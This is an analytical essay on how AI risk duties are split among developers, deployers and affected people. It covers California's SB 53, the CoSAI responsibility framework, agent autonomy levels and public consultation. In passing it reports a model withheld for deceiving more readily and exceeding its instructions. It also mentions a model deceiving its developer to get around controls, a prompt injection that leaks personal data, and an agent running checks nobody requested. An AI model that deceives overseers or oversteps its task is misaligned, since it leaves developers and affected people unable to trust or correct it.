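These laws, like the EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models, closely follow the argument for focusing on developers. They bind a handful of companies and address dangers that deployers could do little about. California's duty to report on internal use also covers models that no customer has seen.

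California's SB 53 still has gaps. Its computing threshold excludes dangerous models trained with fewer operations. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably have to qualify in another way, for instance because the model deceived its developer to get around controls and so showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A tool that wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants is far below the law's threshold for catastrophe, so the law would not help the applicant in the hiring example.

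### GPT-6.1 Astra and the developer as its own judge

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly in alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It deceived more readily than OpenAI's earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions while carrying out a task.

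Only the developer, OpenAI, could compare the model with its predecessors and withhold it from every customer at once. A software firm could have refused to build on it, but only after release, and probably without knowing the test results. The decision to withhold it also shows that a developer's risk management can stop a product that the company had strong commercial reasons to sell.

But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. The public learned about a case in which the company was strict, but has no similar information about cases in which it may have been lenient. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

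SB 53 only partly answers this objection. California can seek a penalty if a company releases a model in breach of its published framework, but the company writes the framework and can set a low standard in it. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that the main duties cover. The EU's maximum of 3% would be at least $15 million for the same company. Independent audits, as in Illinois, should make it harder to misreport test results, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't make the standard stricter.

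People who want developers to carry the duties can still let a regulator set the standard and require developers to meet it. This is better than developer-only risk management, because a developer's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Competition

A careful developer may lose business to a careless one. Suppose thorough testing costs each of two developers $50 million. If only one tests, it also loses $400 million in sales because it releases later, so each would be wary of testing alone. If a law makes both test, neither gains a lead, and the cost of testing falls from $450 million to $50 million for each.

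*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the same problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage itself while the safety benefits go mostly to society. On average, its experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between developers or states at 16.6% over five years if current practices continue. This estimate rests on personal judgement rather than a measured frequency, but it shows how seriously the panel took the problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for such pressure by letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

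The Astra decision shows that companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. But OpenAI soon had another model to sell, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, 2026). A longer delay would be a harder test of a company's caution.

Competition is therefore a strong objection to voluntary promises but a much weaker one to legal duties that bind every competitor. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's summary, draws a similar conclusion and calls for rules with enforcement. Even under state or national laws, though, a developer may still face rivals abroad that don't have to follow them.

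### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a developer-focused approach. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Others can then run the model on their own computers, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer may not know who has a copy, and can't recall the copies or force anyone to install a correction.

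A developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before it publishes the weights, which strengthens the case for duties before release when the model has the most dangerous capabilities. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so a large developer can't avoid its duties by giving the weights away. A developer with little revenue would be exempt from most of those duties, however capable its model.

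For ordinary faults, open weights make a correction by the model company less valuable. If half of the 2,000 employers in the career-gap example use downloaded copies of the model, and only a quarter of those install the corrected version, the correction reaches 1,250 employers instead of 2,000. The total cost rises from $3.4 million to about $13.5 million, slightly less than the $15 million it would cost if every employer checked its own results. If the remaining 750 employers also reread their résumés with gaps, the total would fall to $7.9 million.

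## The case for dividing duties between developers and deployers

A developer can correct a faulty model for every customer at once, but much of the harm a model does depends on its customers' decisions. For example, an employer might choose to use the same language model to draft a job advertisement and to score the applicants. The recruiter can see a mistake in the advertisement and quickly correct it, but a mistake in the scoring can keep someone from getting a job, and nobody at the employer may ever notice.

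### The same model in different settings

A simple formula separates what the deployer decides from what the developer decides:

expected harm per year = number of cases × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average harm per uncaught error

A hypothetical model sorts messages into urgent and routine and gets 1% of them wrong. A furniture shop uses it on 50,000 customer emails a year. Staff catch nine in ten of the 500 mistakes, and each of the other 50 wastes about $2 worth of a customer's time, for a total harm of $100. A hospital uses the same model on 50,000 referral letters, and its staff also catch nine in ten mistakes. Each mistake they miss delays a patient's treatment, which does $20,000 of harm on average, for a total of $1 million. If the hospital stopped checking, the total would be $10 million.

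In this invented example, the developer could halve the error rate, which would save the hospital's patients $500,000 a year with the checks in place, or $5 million without them. At the original error rate, the checks save them $9 million a year. Both precautions may be worth having, since the developer's improvement would also reach every other hospital. But only the hospital can provide the checks, and it alone decided to use the model on referrals.

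The error rate can also change from one setting to another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version, with a second AI agent acting as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but success in the developer's offices was a poor guide to how the system would do elsewhere.

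Deployers can also train the people who use a system, for instance by teaching recruiters that a score of 64 may mean much the same as a score of 70. They hold the records of outcomes, including how well the new employees performed.

A deployer can also decide not to use AI at all. Schools in New York City and Los Angeles restricted student use of generative AI in 2026. A school district can make such a decision without showing that a model is defective. The developer could hardly make it for the district, because a chatbot that worries a primary school may suit an accountant. The district's power is also limited, because pupils can still use a chatbot at home.

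Companies that sell AI make much the same argument, though they benefit when duties go to their customers instead. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, argued in a post for BSA (2024), a software trade association, that developers typically can't see their customers' data and don't make the consequential decisions, while deployers typically don't design the tools. Still, its account of who knows what agrees with that of Reed and colleagues, although Microsoft funded their research and has a similar interest.

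Deployers do not fully control the setting in which AI is used, because a developer of specialised products can rule out some settings by refusing to build for them. Workday, for example, says that it chooses not to build tools for intrusive productivity monitoring or biometric surveillance. Ruling out settings this way is much harder for the maker of a general-purpose model.

### One responsible party per component

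The most detailed industry scheme for dividing duties comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Under what is called a shared responsibility model, providers and customers split the work of security. Roughly, the provider protects what it runs, such as the data centre, and the customer protects what it puts there, such as its files and employees' accounts.

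The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has adapted this model to AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the group's board approved on 26 May, expands earlier three-layer versions to five layers:

- **Business and usage:** the organisation's reasons and rules for using AI, including compliance with the law of its industry. In the hiring example, this is the employer's layer.
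- **Information:** the data that goes into the system and who may see it. This layer also covers employees' use of outside AI tools that nobody approved.
- **Application:** the product built on the model, with its safety checks and access controls. The software firm makes this.
- **Platform:** the computers and services that run the model, often a cloud company's.
- **Model provider:** the model itself, including its training data, its testing and the record of its known weaknesses.

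The framework's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others can do the work. For staff training, the framework makes the application developer responsible but the organisation accountable. The software firm might therefore write the course, but the employer would have to answer for a recruiter who never took it.

CoSAI's main example is a customer-service chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection, an attack that uses text to make a model ignore its instructions. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to the attack and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is responsible for the barriers that keep the damage from spreading, and the application developer for checking inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to the database. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for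 deciding which data it could reach and for having an incident plan. Each party can start repairing its own part without waiting for the others to accept blame.

The customer's share depends on the type of service it buys. Software as a service is a finished application. With platform as a service, the customer gets models and tools and builds its own application. Infrastructure as a service is little more than computing power. CoSAI's detailed lists divide some of the main tasks as follows:

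| Task | Finished application | Platform | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for use and staff training | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Design of the application and its safety systems | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions to the model | Application developer | Customer | Customer |
| Running the model | Provider | Provider | Customer |

An employer that bought a finished screening tool would mainly be responsible for how it used the tool. If it built one on a cloud platform instead, it would also take on most of the software firm's work.

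The framework is inconsistent with its own rule. It marks many layers as "shared", and its summary table lists the provider as managing every layer of every type of service, including layers that the same table says the customer fully owns. CoSAI defines a shared layer as one where each side has its own complementary obligations, so a finer division might remove the overlap. But an employer and its supplier would have to work out that division themselves, which is the kind of dispute the framework should prevent.

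CoSAI's framework is also narrow. CoSAI works on security and describes fairness, bias detection and safety as outside its scope, although the framework does ask model providers to test for bias. The framework therefore offers little to a job applicant who loses points for a career gap. It leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts.

CoSAI's members also have an interest in how duties are divided. The framework's contributors and reviewers include staff of Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google, Intel and Meta, all of which sell AI or the equipment and services it needs. The framework lists faster sales and lower support costs among the benefits for vendors. The division may still be right, but customers have good reason to check any share of the work that a supplier assigns to them.

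### Starting from the harm

Another way to divide duties is to start with a particular harm and identify who can prevent it. Researchers who favour this approach object to managing AI one component at a time, because harm often comes from how components interact with each other and with people. They compare managing AI this way to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. New Orleans afterwards got a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but that could not repair the depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to the disaster.

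Their proposal has four recommendations for policymakers:

1. Map the technical and organisational parts of the system that contribute to the harm.
2. Make deployers assess and reduce the risks of their own specific uses, rather than every risk that AI might pose.
3. Rely less on developers and deployers acting alone, by requiring or encouraging them to bring in outside experts, including for decisions about where to intervene.
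4. Invest in the research, staff and facilities needed to evaluate AI in real use.

Under the second recommendation, an employer would need to find out how its screening tool affects applicants with career gaps, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. US federal agencies already have to assess individual uses of AI in this way, under guidance that the Biden administration issued in 2024 and the Trump administration reissued in 2025.

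The third recommendation is the main difference from CoSAI's scheme, in which companies divide the work among themselves. It draws on *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009), which argued that setting and enforcing standards requires independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. Companies tend to have technical expertise and the capacity to act, but they are not independent of their commercial interests and don't represent the people their products affect.

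The proposal's worked example is image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing intimate images without consent and using AI to make fake ones of real people. Some of these images end up in training data. Several model developers have promised to keep them out, but the organisations that compile datasets could remove them once, before any model is trained on the data. They could get help from groups that victims trust, such as StopNCII, which keeps a database for identifying such images.

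A developer is well placed to reduce the abusive images its model produces, by stress-testing the model and filtering its output. It would still need outside help to define what counts as abuse. Other companies can limit the images' circulation. Payment firms can refuse to serve businesses that sell them, and the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when a victim gives notice.

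The case is good support for assigning duties to those who have control, but weak support for assigning them to deployers, because most of the work falls to dataset compilers, model developers and platforms. The deployer might be someone running a website that makes fake nude images to order, and telling that person to assess the risks would be pointless because the harmful images are the product. A duty to assess one's own uses suits organisations that intend to obey the law, as most hospitals and employers presumably do.

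### What AI agents change

Dividing duties in advance is easier when someone can predict what a system will do. With an AI agent, the deployer sets a goal and the agent works out the steps. An employer might tell an agent to fill an accounts clerk's job. The agent looks up the shortlisted applicants online, sends their names to a background-checking service run by another company, and rejects one because of a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The employer never asked for background checks, and neither the software firm nor the model company designed the agent to run them.

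Several firms may have adapted the agent, in sequence or in parallel, before the employer got it, and Reed and colleagues point out that none of them fully knows what the others have done. An agent can also recruit other agents, including untrustworthy ones, and its behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions. A division of duties that is suitable at launch may therefore no longer suit the agent six months later.

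Other companies often make the tools that agents use, such as the background-checking service. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that these companies count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. Model developers still have some of the work to do, however. For example, preventing an agent from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable if the model's developer does it than if every firm that builds on the model adds its own safeguard.

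CoSAI's framework sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent keeps primary accountability. At levels 2 and 3, a person approves the agent's plans or watches it work, and accountability for its behaviour shifts to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, where people step in only for exceptions or review the results afterwards, the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability with the application developer. The organisation using the agent must always set the agent's limits and decide when a person takes over. For levels 4 and 5, CoSAI also asks for tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment.

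CoSAI's (2026) announcement of the framework gives the example of an agent that negotiates with suppliers for a financial firm. The platform company is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the application developer for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for its business rules. If the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept, the parties should already know who is responsible for the failure.

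The levels have two weaknesses. At levels 4 and 5, two parties share accountability for the agent's behaviour, so the rule of one accountable party does not apply where it would be most useful. An employer could also benefit from carelessness. If it stopped approving each step, the agent's level would rise and accountability for its behaviour would pass to the supplier, even though the employer made the change. The employer's continuing duty to set limits reduces this problem, but it would be simpler to hold whoever raises an agent's autonomy accountable for doing so.

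### Strong suppliers and weak customers

The main objection to dividing duties is that the stronger party may decide how they are divided. A model company with thousands of customers can write standard terms that make each customer responsible for checking every output, and an employer with 30 staff lacks the bargaining power to change them. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, an undated report on a discussion convened by the research programme AI Singapore, describes "take it or leave it" contracts where deployers have few developers to choose from. Banks do better, because they are directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems and so have reason to negotiate specific terms. Laws on unfair contract terms also limit how far a company can shift its risks to customers by contract, but a small employer would have to know about these laws and be willing to go to court.

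Defenders of divided duties can reply that each party should have duties only over what it controls, and should be given the information needed to carry them out. Under that rule, a contract could not make the employer answer for how the model company trained its model. If the employer had to check its rejections for bias, the software firm would have to hand over its test results. Reed and colleagues propose something similar for regulated industries. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also answer for risks according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

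British financial regulation offers some evidence that this can work. When firms outsource services, the Financial Conduct Authority requires them to ensure that suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. When a rule binds every buyer, buyers can get terms that one buyer alone could not. Microsoft's funding is unlikely to explain this part of the argument, which would place more duties on companies like Microsoft.

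The reply is much weaker when the supplier can decide who has control. The software firm could add an option to have a person review low scores, leave it off by default, and later argue that the employer controlled the outcome, even though the employer might have nobody with the time to read the résumés.

Sometimes no supplier has the information a customer needs, as with faults that arise only when parts are combined. Customers also may not know what to ask for, and even complete test results are of little use to an employer with nobody who can interpret them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that deployers of agents also need technical means of monitoring and overriding what the agents do.

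Legal duties to share information can have large exceptions. Under an amendment to the EU's AI Act adopted in June 2026, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must help that company, including by disclosing known failures. But the original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The exception is reasonable if the warning stops such use, but much less so if the provider expects customers to ignore it.

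Deployers may also prefer not to know about problems with their AI. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm creates evidence that it knew about a problem when it monitors its AI closely, while a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance. For example, an employer that audited its rejections and found a pattern might be worse off than one that never looked. A duty to keep and review records would remove much of the advantage of not looking, if somebody enforced it.

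Even if both firms had all the information they needed, the applicant would gain no power. CoSAI's framework lists eight kinds of actor, and none is a person on whom others use the system. Because she controls no part of the tool, a rule based on control rightly gives her no duties, but it also gives her no right to see or challenge her score.

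## The case for giving affected people a say, and what participation has changed

Supporters of giving the job applicant a say argue from what affected people know, what they are entitled to and what they stand to lose, because the case cannot rest on control. These arguments support giving affected people different amounts of power, but none supports giving them all of it.

### What affected people know

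People often know facts about their own lives that the builders of a system would not think to look for. An engineer at the software firm might guess that parents have career gaps, but she is less likely to know that many accounts clerks in one region work only during the tax season, so six years of regular seasonal work look like six career gaps.

In a well-documented case from farming, radioactive caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl accident fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne described how official scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks, because they relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the hill soils were peaty. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might absorb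 the caesium. The farmers objected that hill sheep lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

But the farmers had watched their flocks for decades, while the applicant sees a single rejection and may not know that a machine scored her. She can't tell that the tool wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 qualified people. Only the firms' records or an organisation that collected many complaints could reveal that. A developer can also learn much of what affected people know by paying for interviews, without giving anyone power over the product. What affected people know is therefore a strong reason to ask them early, but not much of a reason to give them a vote.

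### Whether bearing a risk gives a right to a say

A surgeon understands the risks of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to accept them. By the same reasoning, when a software firm accepts a 2% rate of wrongful rejection by its screening tool, it makes a decision that belongs partly to the applicants. This argument would hold even if the applicants had nothing useful to add and involving them didn't improve the tool.

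The comparison with medicine is limited. If the tool needed the consent of all 10,000 qualified applicants, any one of them could block it for the rest. Applicants could realistically share in a collective decision, but they would have much less say than a patient does, because the majority may outvote some of them.

Being affected is also a very broad qualification. An employer that moves across town affects the cafés near its old office, but few people would give the café owners a vote on the move. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of including everyone affected, taken literally, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. The principle is easier to defend for serious risks that someone else imposes and that people can't reasonably avoid. A hiring tool that most employers in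 town use would probably meet those conditions, while a program that recommends films would not.

Citizens already have a say in general rules, such as whether employers may screen applicants by machine at all, because they elect the legislators who regulate AI. But no legislature is going to set the cut-off for screening accounts clerks, so somebody else has to accept the risk of that cut-off on the applicants' behalf.

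Few Americans seem to want AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 people, carried out in November and December 2025, in which 15% said they trusted AI companies to make these decisions. The companies ranked last among the institutions in the survey, below the federal government (20%) and far below independent experts (43%). The result undermines any claim that companies make these decisions with public support, but it doesn't show that people want citizen panels to make them.

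### Who has reason to press for safety

The Delphi experts considered affected people highly vulnerable but gave them little responsibility. People who bear a harm have a reason to press for reducing it, and the companies may not share that reason.

Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year and each loses $3,000, for a total of $600,000. The software firm could prevent this for $250,000, but would save itself only $50,000 in complaints and lost contracts. The firm would be better off doing nothing, even though the applicants as a group would want it to spend the money.

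The same figures show why applicants rarely exert pressure. Before applying, each of the 10,000 qualified people faces a 2% chance of losing $3,000, an expected loss of $60. Two evenings at a public meeting could easily cost more than that in time and childcare. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise much better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Software firms are one such small group. The argument from incentives is therefore more convincing for trade unions or disability organisations, which pay people to do this work, than for individual applicants.

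Affected people also have conflicting interests. When the tool wrongly rejects one applicant, the job goes to another, who has no reason to complain. People who would be harmed but would not pay for prevention may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. These are both reasons not to give any one group of affected people sole control.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in city planning, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs, which rank practices by how much power they give to people outside the organisation in charge. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation at all. A firm would be on the lowest rung if it set up a panel of applicants only to advertise their approval. It would be one rung higher if it answered their complaints with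 a class on writing résumés that machines can read, as though the applicants were the problem. The other six rungs look like this in the hiring example:

| Rung | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The firm | The firm tells applicants that software scores their résumés |
| Consultation | The firm, after asking | The firm surveys applicants about career gaps |
| Placation | The firm, with a few outsiders present | Applicants hold two of nine seats on the board that sets the cut-off |
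| Partnership | Both sides together | The firm and an applicants' association must agree on any change to the scoring |
| Delegated power | Mainly the affected people, on some matters | The association holds most of the seats on a committee for career gaps |
| Citizen control | The affected people | The association runs its own screening service |

Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism", because the people in charge can still do as they like. If affected people are included for what they know, consultation is enough, provided that someone listens. If they are included because they are entitled to a say, they need at least partnership, since a person who can only comment on a risk has no part in deciding whether to accept it. Forms of participation short of partnership can still put pressure on a firm if affected people can embarrass it in public or sue it.

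The ladder measures how much power participants have, not how good the resulting decisions are. A committee of applicants with full control could choose a worse scoring method than the engineers would have. Arnstein also acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group.

### Representation, competence and cost

A general-purpose model may affect hundreds of millions of people, and nobody can speak for all of them. Organisers often choose participants at random so that they resemble the population. But a group that makes up 1% of the population would have only about ten members among 1,000 participants, too few to show how much the group's members disagree. The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects more fundamentally that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many" (quoted in Petit and Oleart, 2026, *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*). In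 her view, random panels require everyone else to defer blindly to a few strangers.

This objection is serious when a random panel would make binding decisions for a whole society, but it has less force when the decision is narrower. The people screened by one hiring tool are easier to identify than the people affected by a language model, and organisations of disabled people or job-seekers already exist. These organisations have their own agendas, but they answer to their members. A firm that consults nobody still decides for all the applicants, with no claim to represent any of them.

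Lay people are at a disadvantage in estimating technical risks. A panel of job-seekers could not work out how often a model makes a certain kind of error, let alone whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. But whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are and who suffers them, and engineers have no special training in judging either. The two tasks are not fully separate, since people need to understand an estimate before they can judge whether the risk is acceptable.

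Lay people can learn a good deal if they have time and a reason to. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how American AIDS activists taught themselves virology and the design of drug trials, won seats on research committees and persuaded scientists to relax rules that kept many patients out of trials. They were unusually motivated, since many of them were dying. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* provides some more recent evidence about ordinary citizens. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, including the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. The organisers compared their views with those of 273 and 67 people, respectively, who had not taken part. The exercise shows that lay people can take on such questions, but not that they reach better answers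 than officials would.

Participation also costs money. Suppose a panel pays 20 applicants $25 an hour for three eight-hour days, or $12,000 in total, and costs another $30,000 to recruit and run. If the software firm holds one panel for a tool it sells to 2,000 employers, the cost is $21 per employer, whereas separate panels for every employer would cost $84 million in total. The software firm can afford a single panel, but that panel can say little about any particular employer's jobs. It might be reasonable to expect small employers only to hear complaints.

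### Participation-washing

The most damaging criticism comes from people who favour participation. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to make its product look more legitimate than it is. They distinguished three kinds of participation, which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) illustrates:

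- **Work:** people contribute to a system, often without pay or consent, as when a company trains a model on its users' data.
- **Consultation:** an organisation asks people what they prefer, for instance in a single focus group.
- **Justice:** communities have a lasting relationship with the developer and help decide whether to build the model at all.

The warning has some historical support. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies widely adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Involving future users made products better and cheaper to develop, but it did not need to benefit the participants and was very unlikely to give them any power. The paper also argues that people can't participate without knowing it, which would rule out those who are unaware that their social media posts were used as training data.

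Petit and Oleart make a similar charge against public authorities. They observed a citizens' panel on AI that the Belgian presidency of the EU Council held over three weekends in early 2024, and a European Commission panel on virtual worlds the year before. The organisers introduced the technology with demonstrations like those at a trade show, and the citizens' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy on investment and partnerships with business. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing" and argue that the policy already reflected lobbying by large technology companies.

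Petit and Oleart have better evidence of how the organisers framed the discussion than of what the framing changed. The citizens might have reached the same conclusions after a more critical introduction, but no second panel heard one for comparison. Petit and Oleart accept that a panel agreeing with current policy is not a problem in itself.

Supporters can answer that a sham consultation is a reason to give participants more power, not to exclude them. This answer works only if participants can actually change decisions. A panel that can change nothing still takes up its members' time, and it may weaken opposition by making a decision look more widely shared than it was.

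### A right to be heard without a duty to act

Some people worry that if affected people are given a role, they will share the blame when something goes wrong. If a panel of applicants failed to notice that the tool marks down seasonal workers, the software firm might say that the applicants had a chance to catch the problem.

A right to be heard need not have this effect, because its holder is free not to use it. If no applicant attends the firm's meeting, the firm still has to test its scoring for bias, whereas applicants with a duty to find faults would have failed in that duty. Legal rights to complain or to get an explanation are also optional to use, so a person who never complains has broken no rule. The low responsibility that the Delphi experts gave to affected people is therefore a reason not to burden them with duties, but not a reason to keep them out of decisions.

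A firm could still use a panel's approval as a defence in court. The law can prevent this by treating approval as irrelevant to whether the firm did its own work properly. People with real power are harder to shield from responsibility. Representatives with a veto who let a faulty tool through have taken part in the decision, and they should at least have to explain it to the people they represent. This is a fair requirement for those who share control, but not for those who were only consulted.

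### What guidance recommends and companies do

Organisations that publish guidance on AI recommend involving outsiders for several reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* reviewed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups but no companies. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders to rebalance decision-making power, and 26 to understand the setting in which people would use a system. Twenty-two recommended it to anticipate risks better, 16 to build public understanding and trust, and 15 to allow public scrutiny.

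The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reasons for involving outsiders were to understand their needs (58%) and their concerns (52%). Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system affects.

Of those surveyed, 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Even if all of the 11% who involved non-users were among the 32%, about two-thirds of the systems that affected non-users involved none of them. Statistical tests found no significant evidence that companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

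Outsiders mostly joined late, to try out a prototype (42%) or test how easy the product was to use (41%). None of the ten people interviewed described setting a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. Management or a customer had usually set it already. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it was limited to details.

Nearly half of those interviewed said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what they had learned. One had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, but said that management cared only about harm to the company's reputation. The company knew about the risks but lacked the incentive to act on them, which is direct evidence against relying on knowledge alone.

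The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 came from a paid survey platform. The researchers advertised the study as being about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so practice elsewhere could well be worse. Universities don't seem to do much better. An earlier review of 80 research papers, cited in the study, found that participants in most of the projects had no influence over the main aims.

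### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public write a model's rules. Anthropic was already training its models on a "constitution", a list of principles such as choosing the less harmful of two answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they produced a second constitution from public input and trained a separate model on each.

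The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them match it by race. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have improved the answers, but it left out people who can be affected by AI without following news about it.

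The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that training could not carry out, 275 statements remained. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

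score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement that 90% of group A and 85% of group B agree with scores 0.765, while one that 98% of A and 60% of B agree with scores 0.588. The cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement would fail, even though about 85% of all participants would support it if A were twice as large as B. The formula stops a large group from overruling a smaller one, but it can't protect a minority too small for the software to detect as a group. Most people with an unusual stake in the outcome would be in such a minority.

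About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it scored almost the same as the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test that measures whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues think may be due to the public's principles on access.

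This is some of the best evidence that lay people can improve a model's rules without making it less capable. But it comes from one pair of models, both now long out of date, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

The researchers also made many of the choices themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles, and decided which proposals were out of scope. They gave the public constitution 95 ideas to match the length of Anthropic's, and reworded the statements for training. Nobody asked the participants what the model should do when two principles conflict.

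Within the experiment, the participants influenced how a model behaved. They also had a small effect on the models Anthropic sold, but Anthropic decided which principles, if any, to take from the research. According to the model card Anthropic published with Claude 3 in March 2024, the company added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### Public-input exercises in 2025 and 2026

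AI companies have since consulted people in more countries but have not given them more power. According to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on public deliberation by 2024.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on public input to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave their reasons. A model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate people's agreement with the Model Spec itself, because the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences.

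OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others. Participants therefore changed the document, but OpenAI never asked them whether the final proposals expressed what they meant. It was also less willing to change its most fundamental rules. OpenAI said that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy.

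The proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt included allowing political content tailored to particular audiences and allowing erotica for adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). In both cases the participants wanted looser rules than the company did, which weakens the argument that affected people will press for less risk. But the participants were judging single answers, mostly as a user would, and the user who asks for a persuasive political message is not the person it will mislead. Consulting users is therefore a poor substitute for consulting the other people their use affects. OpenAI also reasonably said that the study could not capture dangers such as mass manipulation.

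The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 exercise on AI agents that Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined. In it, 503 people from the United States and India read balanced briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, and became more open to these if a person had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

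These answers are sensible and useful to a company designing an agent, but none of the six companies publicly promised to follow them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), published four months later, lists the findings without naming a product decision that they changed. The companies may have acted on the results privately, but the public record shows only that they consulted people.

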